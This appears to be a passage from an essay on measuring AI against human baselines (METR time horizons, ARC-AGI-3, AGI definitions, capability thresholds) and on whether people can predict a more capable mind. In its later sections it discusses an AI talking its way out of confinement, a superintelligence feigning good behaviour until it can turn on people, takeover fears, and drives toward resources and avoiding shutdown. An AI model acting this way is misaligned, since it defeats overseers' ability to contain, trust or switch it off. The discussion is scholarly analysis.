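To find the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the system usually completes and some that it usually fails. The best models now succeed at most of METR's hardest tasks, so METR can't tell precisely how much longer a task they could handle. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the plausible range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

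The long tasks are also the ones with the least human data. Of the 228 tasks in the January set, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. The other 26 have estimated times. Some tasks estimated at 20 hours probably take ten, and a model that solves them will look better than it is. In March, METR (2026) said that correcting for this kind of error might cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut.

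Equal multiples of human time aren't equal steps in difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while outside that range difficulty rises much as METR assumes. Extending AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The smooth line on METR's chart may therefore not show a steady climb in intelligence.

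### What the time horizon leaves out

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus points out that the chart is only about software and that 50% is a low success rate. He also notes that the models have plenty of room to improve on METR's existing tasks if we demand 80% or 95%. A 50% success rate would be too low for an employee, but it can be very useful if failures do little harm and are easy to spot, and very dangerous if an attacker can keep trying.

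Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. METR concedes much of the point about tasks, which are scored automatically, involve no other people, and rarely penalize mistakes. The people timed are experts but new to the task, so METR compares an eight-hour horizon to what a new hire could do in a day, and warns that someone who knew the project would be faster. METR also found that horizons were about as long in mathematics as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen.

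Companies' own records show how much difference realistic work makes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often its agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The 50% horizon for research at OpenAI was therefore probably still under four hours in October.

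In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such figures that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do at work, and that the gap is growing. The first claim seems right if people read the chart as a forecast of what an AI employee could do. But the success rate on the longest tasks more than doubled in seven months, so the figures are less reassuring about how fast AI is improving.

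METR has started to include tasks that need more judgment. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), has much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

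AI and people can also be compared on the same budget instead of the same task. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person achieve equal improvements. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where people spend very roughly $2,500 worth of work on each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models had horizons between $0 and $3,300. Since an AI achieves more than people on budgets below its horizon and less on budgets above it, whether the same system outperforms the same people can depend on how much there is to spend.

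### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to testing the third rule. It is a set of simple turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Its predecessor, ARC-AGI-2, also assumed very little knowledge, but its puzzles came with solved examples instead of requiring the player to explore.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the human baseline comes from about 500 members of the public who played the games and were not selected for skill at puzzles. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. This leaves out those who gave up or failed, so the baseline represents somewhat better play than the typical person's. A system loses marks if it uses more actions than people did, because a player who tries everything can finish a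 level without understanding much.

Earlier in 2026, the best models scored close to 0% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on one version of the test and 99.9% on another.

The two versions used the same games but different harnesses, meaning the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it has chosen to write from one request to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and compresses the record when it gets too long. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra scored 96.7% even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none".

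OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that the same two features raised the scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. After Astra's release, many people compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Sol had used the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made this mistake too.

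The Standard harness is better for comparing models, since they all play under the same conditions. For comparing Astra with people, the other score seems fairer. The human players remembered their previous moves, and it would be odd to call someone bad at a game because she played badly with amnesia. ARC Prize answers that a future AGI should be able to manage with the notebook. But the human players weren't tested that way and might have found it hard.

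With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient than AI for longer. So if the baseline is the general public and the tasks are these games, an AI system now meets the third rule.

It is less clear that the system had "the same experience" as the human players. ARC Prize counted only experience within the game. Astra had already trained on more text than anyone could read, and the human players had lived in a world of objects, walls and obstacles for decades. Chollet's definition of intelligence requires some allowance for both, but nobody knows how to calculate that allowance.

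### A profile of ten abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, count an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They base their test on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built up from a century of test results. It has ten abilities worth ten points each. Their scores for two OpenAI models are:

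| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories because it couldn't keep learning from experience. A person who starts a new job knows much more about it after a month, while a model that has finished training begins each conversation much as it began the last, unless other software gives it information from earlier ones. The scores are now out of date. *AI #196*, a November 2026 newsletter by thezvi, lists OpenAI's Astra 6.2 and Google's Gemini Neon among the latest models, and these would probably score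 higher on several rows.

The test combines two of the four rules. The total is a weighted average, but only a score of 100 counts as AGI, so a system must reach the adult level in every ability. A system with zero for storing memories and full marks for the other nine abilities would score 90 and wouldn't qualify, however far above human level it was at those nine.

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to weighting the ten abilities equally. With equal weights, a system that scores 90% on speed gains nine points towards general intelligence. He doubts that a system that can't retain new information should count as generally intelligent. If storing memories were worth 30 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70, GPT-5's total would drop from 57 to 44. If the ten scores were multiplied instead of added, its total would be zero.

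But we don't usually say that people who can no longer form memories have lost their general intelligence. In a discussion on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, David Duffy compares language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder that severely damages memory. He doesn't think such deficits stop someone from being generally intelligent. Memory loss this severe does make it very hard to hold down a job, so how much memory should count depends on whether we want to know what kind of mind something has or what it can be trusted to do.

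### Has general intelligence already arrived?

That discussion was about a February 2026 comment in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego. They argue that current language models already have general intelligence.

They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They require breadth across many fields and reasonable depth in each, but drop other requirements that people often add. A general intelligence needn't be perfect, because no person is, and it needn't master every subject, work the way a brain does or surpass people. Chen says that if individual humans have general intelligence, current models do too.

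Johnson sets out their three tiers of evidence in an article for the university. The first is ordinary conversation and literacy. In one study, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The second, expert tier includes gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The third, superhuman tier is revolutionary scientific discovery. The four authors think the best models have reached the first two tiers, and that it would be unfair to demand the third because hardly any people reach it.

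How general an AI system looks depends largely on the human baseline. A model that can pass exams in law, medicine and physics looks very general compared with one ordinary person, but it has obvious gaps compared with everything that people can do collectively.

Philosophers who replied on Daily Nous mostly thought the argument was hasty. Daniel Story noticed that the definition seems to shift: the authors define general intelligence by what humans can do, but when critics say that humans also control bodies, the authors call this requirement anthropocentric. They could reply that moving isn't a cognitive task, but someone would then have to decide which tasks are cognitive, and the verdict may depend on that decision, as it does with any list of tasks.

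Will Conner objects that, at least plausibly, a general intelligence must be able to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them adaptively. The authors answer that the Oracle of Delphi would be intelligent even if it only ever answered questions, but Conner thinks this needs far more argument. He also criticises their claim that general intelligence doesn't require a body. They point out that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent, and he replies that it might be intelligent without being generally intelligent.

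Elisa Freschi objects that children learn a language from far less data than a model needs. The authors don't think this matters, because a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a year. The disagreement is over whether to use the second or the third rule. The ten years are irrelevant to how well the master plays chess, but they are the best evidence we have of how well she would play a new game.

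Tim Maudlin rejects the idea that behaviour alone can show that a machine is intelligent. A machine that looked up its replies in an enormous table, listing a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to some length, would talk as well as a person, but nobody would call it intelligent. When a person behaves intelligently, we also know that she has a human brain and isn't reading the answers off a phone, and Maudlin says it isn't prejudice to take this into account.

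The table shows that behaviour doesn't define intelligence. It is weaker evidence about language models, which can't be such tables because there are far too many possible conversations to store. They must have some way of producing good answers to questions nobody has asked before. It is fair to ask whether this counts as intelligence, but the answer has little to do with whether a system can outperform people, just as a program can beat a chess player whether or not it understands chess.

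Chen and his colleagues also set aside Goldfeder and colleagues' view that even humans lack general intelligence. Kenny Easwaran thinks setting it aside is the important step. Turing showed that computation can be universal, but Easwaran doubts that Turing would have said the same of intelligence, which plausibly includes acting in time.

### A vague line still has two sides

The four authors accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but they say it is still clear, for example, that people have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't.

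This is good reasoning. Nobody can name the second at which day becomes night, but noon is in the day and midnight is in the night. It would be a mistake to conclude that day and night don't differ because there is no exact boundary between them. The same mistake would let us prove that nobody is tall, because one millimetre never turns a short person into a tall one.

But the argument establishes only that there are clear cases. The authors still have to show that today's language models are among them, since a critic can accept everything they say about vagueness and think that these models are borderline cases.

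Dusk may also be the wrong comparison, because it is an intermediate level of a single quantity, light. AI systems have some features of general intelligence to an extraordinary degree and almost entirely lack others, which makes them more like a houseboat. Whether a houseboat is a house doesn't depend on how much of something it has, and examining it more closely won't settle the question. A tax inspector and a harbour master could classify it differently, and both could be right for their own purposes.

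An AI system could also be clearly above the human level. If it outperformed both the best person and teams of experts at nearly everything, learned faster and cost less, all four rules would give practically the same answer with any baseline. The choice of rule matters so much now because today's systems are far less uniform.

### A contract with AGI in it

A lot of money depended on such a threshold in OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it.

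This gave both companies a stake in whether a system counted as AGI. OpenAI could free itself from obligations by declaring AGI, and Microsoft could lose access to the technology just as it became most valuable. The definition didn't specify how much work counts as "most", or who the humans are. In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had also agreed on a financial test, under which AGI meant systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profit. Profit is measurable, but it is a strange test of intelligence because it also depends on how many customers a system has and what OpenAI charges them.

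In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 and include models built after AGI. But OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft only until the panel confirmed AGI, so the panel's decision on a question philosophers haven't settled could have ended payments worth billions.

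In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms again. OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030 regardless of technological progress, up to a total cap, and Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The companies had previously tried relying on a board's judgment, a profit figure and a panel before settling on fixed dates. This suggests that reaching AGI is a poor trigger for large payments when both sides can argue about whether it has happened. It doesn't prove that the term is meaningless, since people can also have good reasons to keep a contract from depending on whether someone is a good father.

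### Thresholds for single abilities

Safety policies mostly use the fourth rule. A capability threshold is the level of one specific ability at which a developer or regulator requires action, regardless of the system's other traits.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. According to Willison, Astra scored 100% on a test called ExploitBench, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%, and 42.4% on the harder ExploitGym, where Sol scored 30.3%. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities.

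That same week, ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and it doesn't think success at them shows that a system can cope with the open-ended real world.

The two judgments are compatible. A system that can break into hospital computers is dangerous even if it can't run a shop, and hospitals have to defend against it before anyone settles whether it has general intelligence. Software can do great harm with no intelligence at all. In 2017 the WannaCry worm, which spread by repeating one simple attack, forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments.

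Capability thresholds are imprecise too. Anthropic has one for AI that speeds up AI research. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company reaches it when its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August Anthropic said it didn't believe it had reached the threshold. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on an index similar to Epoch's had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range from 1.5 to 2.8.

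Whether Anthropic has crossed its line depends on how much of the speed-up AI caused, as well as on whether 1.9 counts as two. METR's best guess is that AI caused about 80% of it, so if progress has doubled, AI alone would account for a factor of about 1.8. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes a post by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and thinks Anthropic has already crossed the line. Outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

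Still, this is a much better argument than one about AGI, because the two sides know what they are trying to measure and more data would bring them closer together. Reaching the threshold also means that Anthropic should make its models harder to steal and monitor its own AI development more closely. If it took these steps at 1.8 when it could have waited until 2, the mistake would do little harm.

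### Reasons to keep a general line

Capability thresholds only cover dangers that someone has thought of. A company that tests for hacking and biological weapons may miss a system that is moderately good at everything and can combine hacking with persuasion, planning and making money, because no single score would be high enough to raise concern. It therefore makes sense to measure generality as well as specific capabilities.

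Lawmakers often set exact thresholds for things that have no clear boundary. People don't become mature on their eighteenth birthday, but a fixed voting age works better than having an official judge each person's maturity. The EU's AI Act similarly presumes that a general-purpose model may pose systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Computation is a crude guide to ability, but developers can calculate it in advance, and no panel has to agree on what intelligence is. Such a threshold will need to change as developers learn to train more capable models with less computation.

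A government planning for pensions or universities needs to know roughly when AI could do most of the work that people do, and it can't work that out from a list of 40 benchmark scores. Forecasters need at least a rough definition of an event before they can estimate its date.

The public also needs something simpler than a table of abilities. "AGI" is short, but one person can use it for a system that matches an average adult and another for one that outperforms every expert, and they can then disagree about when it will arrive. It is clearer to say that a system does most office tasks at least as well as the median office worker, at the same cost. This takes only a few more words, anyone can understand it, and an employer could check it.

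## Can a mind predict what a more capable mind will do?

Once an AI system is clearly better than people at something important, people have to plan around it without being able to do what it does. This may look hopeless if a mind can't fully grasp consequences beyond its own level. That objection combines two worries, that people can't foresee what a more capable mind will do and that they can't understand or check its work afterwards. The two need separate answers, and foresight is easier to reason about exactly.

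### Vinge's wall

In the 1960s Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wanted to write about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell turned him down, saying "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can't give a character better ideas than he can think of himself. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, opens with Vinge's account of the rejection. Yudkowsky wrote much of the site's material on AI.

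Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, applied this to history. He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and expected that intelligence to create still greater intelligence even faster. He called the event a singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded". He said science-fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future".

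Vinge then made several predictions about the other side of the wall. For example, he thought that nobody could keep a superhuman AI locked up. If you were confined to your house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than you, a year of your time would pass in about 32 seconds of theirs. Vinge had little doubt that within a few years you would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. He predicted the escape without saying what the advice would be.

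In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson asked Vinge to stop calling the future after superintelligence "unknowable", because the word discouraged people from thinking about it. Vinge replied that his intuition still favoured that strong claim but that he had no "killer argument" for it. He was more confident of a milder claim, that progress in a superhuman world would be qualitatively different and less knowable than in the past. Hanson found it hard to object much to that (Hanson 1998, *Singularity*).

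### If you could predict every move

Yudkowsky's argument is more precise. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* uses the example of Deep Blue, and the argument has four steps:

1. If you could predict Deep Blue's move in every position, you could make the same moves yourself.
2. If you made the same moves, you would play as well as Deep Blue.
3. You don't play as well as Deep Blue.
4. So there are positions in which you can't predict its move.

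Deep Blue's programmers also lost the ability to predict their program's moves unaided once it played better chess than they did.

The argument works for chess, where anyone can move the pieces, but its first step doesn't hold everywhere. A spectator who knew exactly where a tennis champion would serve still couldn't hit the serve, and someone who correctly predicted that a billionaire would buy a newspaper might not be able to buy it first. If a more capable mind's advantage is in strength, speed or money, people could in theory foresee all its choices and still lose to it.

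The conclusion also covers only some positions. A beginner can predict that a grandmaster will recapture a queen or make the only legal move out of check. She might guess 37 of his 40 moves correctly and lose because of the other three. Arbital also makes an exception for games as simple as noughts and crosses, where people know perfect play.

A commenter on *Vinge's Principle* objects that people could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its program on paper, but they couldn't finish before the game ended. Someone with a second copy of the program could predict the moves in time, but could then also play as well as Deep Blue by using the copy's moves, so this is not a counterexample. Running a copy is still useful in practice, because a developer can test an AI system and see what it does without being able to work that out herself. The test is informative if real situations are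 similar enough to it. It also helps if the system behaves consistently, and *Keep the Future Human* (2023) points out that AI systems often give different outputs to the same input because of built-in randomness.

### Foreseeing the result

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky describes a friend driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. At each junction, he doesn't know whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight. Yet he is confident that they will arrive at the airport, and would be just as confident if the friend lived on the other side of the city.

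Chess ratings allow us to put numbers on this kind of confidence. Under the Elo system, a player whose rating is *d* points higher than her opponent's has an expected score of:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With a gap of 400 points, the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91.

| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
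| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 676 (best program in 2020 against Carlsen's peak) | 0.98 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

An expected score of 0.99 could mean that the stronger player wins 98 of 100 games and draws two. Suppose an observer has an even chance of guessing each of that player's 40 moves in a game. She will guess all 40 in about one game in a trillion. She can still tell who will probably win without guessing any of the moves, and she can be more confident when the gap in skill is larger.

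An Arbital thought experiment shows how odd this knowledge is. In every position, you assign a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves. If you have no idea how it will open, you can give each of the 20 legal first moves 5%. A second player, RandomBlue, then picks its moves at random with exactly your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but you expect Deep Blue to do far better. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, the move is probably good for a reason you missed, whereas an unlikely move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

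One commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* objected that we can't predict a pinball's path either, but we know it will end up in the hole at the bottom, and that doesn't make gravity intelligent. Another replied that you can work out where the ball will end up from the probabilities of each bounce, but with Kasparov the probabilities of each move aren't enough, and you also have to know that he is trying to win. A third compared Kasparov to a thermostat, which keeps a room at the right temperature although nobody can say when it will switch the heating on.

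The third commenter seems right that there is nothing mysterious here. We can predict the result whenever something reliably corrects its course towards a known target. But we need evidence that it is reliable, such as the thermostat's design or the record of Kasparov's games. An Elo rating summarizes such a record, though the Elo formula is less certain for very large rating gaps, because players so far apart rarely meet.

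### Why there is no general shortcut

The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, supports part of Yudkowsky's argument. It shows that with enough extra time, computers can solve problems that no program can solve in less time. For example, there are problems that a program can solve in about *n*³ steps, where *n* is the length of the input, but that no program can solve in *n*² steps.

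The proof uses the same trick as Legg's theorem about predictors. Imagine a program called Contrary. Its input is the text of another program, *n* symbols long. Contrary runs that program on its own text for *n*² of the program's steps and then gives the opposite answer, saying "no" if the program said "yes" and "yes" otherwise. Keeping track of someone else's program takes some extra work, but *n*³ steps are enough for long inputs. Could a faster program always give the same answers as Contrary in *n*² steps? If we feed that program's own text to Contrary, Contrary runs it to the end and says the opposite. So the faster program gets at least that input wrong. (The full proof also has to deal with programs whose text is too short for this to work, which it does by padding them out.)

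Suppose a method could predict, in *n*² steps, what any program would answer after *n*³ steps. It could then produce all of Contrary's answers in *n*² steps, which is impossible. So no general method can predict slow computations quickly.

But many particular computations have shortcuts. Yudkowsky gives the example of a coin that starts with heads showing and turns over once a minute. Because 100 is even, we know it will show heads after 100 minutes without imagining each turn. Even with Contrary, the theorem only guarantees that a fast predictor will make some mistakes, and the predictor might still be right nearly all the time. Nobody has shown whether an advanced AI's decisions would be more like Contrary's answers or the coin.

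The theorem also matters for the threshold claim because Contrary and its would-be predictors can all run on the same universal computer, differing only in how much time they have. So even if no kind of mind is higher than ours, we couldn't count on foreseeing what a much faster one would do. Vinge called speed superintelligence "weak superhumanity", and his example of a prisoner whose masters think slowly requires only this kind. He contrasted it with "strong superhumanity", saying that a dog's mind wouldn't reach human insight however fast it ran.

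### When nobody is sure of the goal

To predict that she will reach the airport, the passenger must know where the driver wants to go. If he is secretly a kidnapper, his driving skill makes her less likely to catch her flight.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone has set up a chess program to lose, in which case it scores nothing. If it is 400 points stronger than its opponent, its expected score drops from 0.91 to 0.9 × 0.91, or about 0.82. If it is 800 points stronger, the expected score is 0.89, and no increase in strength can raise it above 0.90. At that point nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about whether the program is trying to win. As a system becomes more capable, the result depends more on its goal.

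Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goals in by hand, but developers of today's AI systems train a system until it behaves as they want, and several different goals could produce the same behaviour in training. *Keep the Future Human* describes a range of possible systems, from those that obey their user to those that act on their own goals and limits, though still for the common good. Between them are systems that mostly obey but refuse to harm others. All of these would do much the same thing if asked to book a flight, but would behave very differently if asked to help with a coup.

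We can try to infer a system's goal from what it has achieved. Arbital suggests that if the past results of its actions have something in common, that may be the goal, and we can expect more of the same. We learn about people this way, and it often works. It is least reliable when a system gets its first chance to do something new, because its record doesn't distinguish between goals that have never conflicted.

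Knowing a more capable mind's goal also leaves much of the outcome unpredictable. If Kasparov is playing you, you can predict that you will lose, but not which of your pieces will still be on the board. Similarly, if a very capable system sets out to cure a disease, we might confidently predict that patients will recover without knowing what else will have changed by then. *Keep the Future Human* observes that a chess program may make moves no human could predict but will only play chess, whereas a general system could also surprise us with the kind of thing it does.

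### Yampolskiy's impossibility proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes what sounds like a much stronger claim in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). He says he has proved that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its ultimate goals.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats the proof. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. She could then make the same decisions, so she would be as smart as it is. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

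This is Yudkowsky's argument about Deep Blue, applied to every decision instead of chess moves, and it has the same gaps. Being able to predict a decision doesn't always mean being able to carry it out. And she would be as smart as the superintelligence only if she could predict all of its decisions, so the proof doesn't rule out her predicting most of them. Yampolskiy's careful wording is consistent with this. *On Controllability of AI* adds that statistical predictions can still be better than random, though it says they will probably be especially limited for superintelligent systems in unfamiliar domains. So the claim differs from Yudkowsky's mostly in emphasis. Arbital explicitly rejects the idea that we can know nothing about minds smarter than ours.

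Two ideas from computation theory also support Yampolskiy's case, according to a summary of it in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020). The first is Rice's theorem. Under this theorem, no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether that program ever outputs the number 7. The same is true of any other question about what a program computes, unless the answer is the same for every program. The second is Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, that the only way to find out what some systems will do is to run them step by step.

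These results have little to do with intelligence. For example, you can start with any positive whole number, halve it if it is even or triple it and add one if it is odd, and keep doing the same to each result. Starting from 26, you reach 1 in 10 steps. Starting from 27, you need 111 steps and go as high as 9,232. Nobody has proved that every starting number reaches 1. The rule has no goals and a child can follow it, but its end result is harder to predict than Kasparov's.

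Rice's theorem is about all possible programs, and engineers can choose which ones to build. They can design a lift controller so simple that they can prove it never opens the doors between floors. So the theorem doesn't show that a safe AI is impossible. But companies design large AI models for performance, and nobody knows how to prove much about what these models will do, so Yampolskiy's worry is reasonable in practice.

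### Does the objection undermine itself?

If people can't know anything about minds above their own level, they can't know whether such minds are dangerous or safe. Critics can therefore argue that it is contradictory to say both "we can't imagine what it will do" and "it will probably kill us."

The charge works against Vinge's strong claim, because someone who believes in an opaque wall can't consistently predict what is behind it. It doesn't work against Yudkowsky's version, because his reasons for alarm don't depend on knowing the AI's moves. He argues that a sufficiently capable system will get what it aims at, and that its aims will probably be bad for us. The limit on prediction doesn't support either claim, so both need other evidence.

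Some kinds of reassurance depend on foreseeing an opponent's moves. Suppose a tenth-century king hears that a twenty-first-century army is coming. He walks round his castle, can't think of any way over the walls, and decides he is safe. His mistake is to treat his own failure to find a winning move as evidence that a stronger opponent won't find one. People make the same mistake when they argue that an AI without a body couldn't hurt anyone because they can't see how it would. If they do see a way and block it, they have only made one move harder. Detailed stories of how AI takes over are just as unlikely to be right about the moves, but fear of a takeover doesn't depend on any particular story being true.

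The comparison with chess also makes the case for alarm look stronger than it is. We trust an Elo rating because it is based on a long record of games. There is no such record for taking over the world, and an AI could be 800 points better than us at chess and no better at politics. The king also knows that he is facing a stronger army, while people disagree about whether that is true of AI.

John Danaher, a legal scholar, makes a related criticism in *Why AI Doomsayers are Like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015). Sceptical theists believe in God and say that humans know too little to conclude that suffering is pointless just because it looks pointless, since God might have reasons we can't understand. Danaher finds similar reasoning in the argument that a superintelligence might behave well for years only because it was waiting for a chance to turn on us. In both cases, we can't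 trust appearances because God or the AI has more knowledge and power than we do. In a summary for IEET, a think tank, he notes that critics of sceptical theism think this reasoning severely undermines what we can claim to know. He thinks the AI version either shows that the fear of superintelligence is absurd or gives people another reason to share it.

Which of these it does probably depends on whether anything could count as evidence that the AI was safe. If good and bad behaviour both confirm that a system is dangerous, the fear is unfalsifiable. But people who worry about deception can instead say that good behaviour is weak evidence when the system knows it is being watched, and stronger evidence when it doesn't, or when researchers can inspect how it reaches its decisions.

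Even if we could predict nothing about what a more capable mind will do, our ignorance would still affect how we should act. Someone who can't tell whether a mushroom is poisonous has no reason to think it is, but she has a good reason not to eat it if she has other food. The mushroom might also cure an illness, and people who are already ill may want to take the risk.

### What people can still predict

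A very crude model of a more capable mind can be useful. In an email discussion of Vinge's ideas (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Hal Finney discussed the comparison of people to insects. A butterfly can't understand human society, but it often escapes capture by avoiding large animals. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived alongside people for a long time. Insects predict human behaviour fairly well at the level of detail that matters to them. Finney concluded that we might similarly predict simple things about far greater minds without understanding their thoughts.

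This is encouraging only up to a point, because crude models work best while the more capable party keeps doing what it has always done. Evolution fitted the butterfly's instincts to a world that had contained large animals for millions of years, but it didn't prepare insects for pesticides, which people invented quickly and for reasons insects couldn't have predicted.

Other predictions don't require a track record. A superintelligence won't send messages faster than light, if our physics is right, and chaos will keep it from forecasting some things in detail. It also usually won't choose a plan that is obviously worse for its goals than another it could carry out, so if we can see a good option, we can expect it to do at least about as well.

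We may even be able to predict some of its methods without knowing its goals. In an example from Arbital, we find a huge alien machine with metal pipes that keep their shape and superconducting cables that carry power efficiently. We might recognise these features and conclude that somebody intelligent had built the machine, without knowing what it was for. Energy is useful for nearly every purpose. For the same reason, we can expect a capable system with almost any ambitious goal to have some use for money, computing power and not being switched off. We can't infer from this how far it would go to get them, since a system whose goals included respecting people's decisions might let them switch it off.

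### A mind and its successor

The limit on prediction also applies to an AI that designs a more capable successor. The AI can't foresee everything the successor will do, because if it could, it would hardly need the successor. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares called reasoning about this problem "Vingean reflection" in a 2015 paper of that name.

Such an AI has to approve a design without knowing which actions the design will lead to, but it can still try to show that something is true of all of them. For example, an AI that runs a power station might try to show that whatever its successor does, the reactor will stay below a certain temperature.

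This is difficult even in theory. Suppose an AI acts only when it has proved that an action is safe, and it designs a faster successor that follows the same rule. Before switching the successor on, it tries to prove that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. If both use the same consistent system of logic, a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 limits what the AI can prove. Such a system can prove "if this statement is provable in this system, then it is true" only for statements that it can already prove. The AI would therefore have to prove the successor's conclusions in advance, so it would lose the benefit of the successor's speed. It can trust a successor that uses a weaker logic, but that successor could then trust only one with a still weaker logic.

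Today's AI systems don't work by proving that their actions are safe, so the theorem may not apply to their successors. An AI designing a successor would have to rely on tests and general arguments, as human developers do, and could make the same mistakes. An AI that cared about its current goals would therefore have some reason to hesitate before building something much smarter than itself.

Arbital points out that an agent faces the same problem when it considers whether to spend another minute thinking. Someone who sleeps on a difficult choice expects to choose better in the morning, but if she already knew what she would choose, she could make that choice tonight.

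## Can a mind understand or check what a more capable mind finds?

People who can't foresee a more capable mind's moves may still be able to understand or check its work afterwards. They might fail because they lack the concepts the work requires, because they have the concepts but can't follow the reasoning, or because they can't confirm that the result is right.

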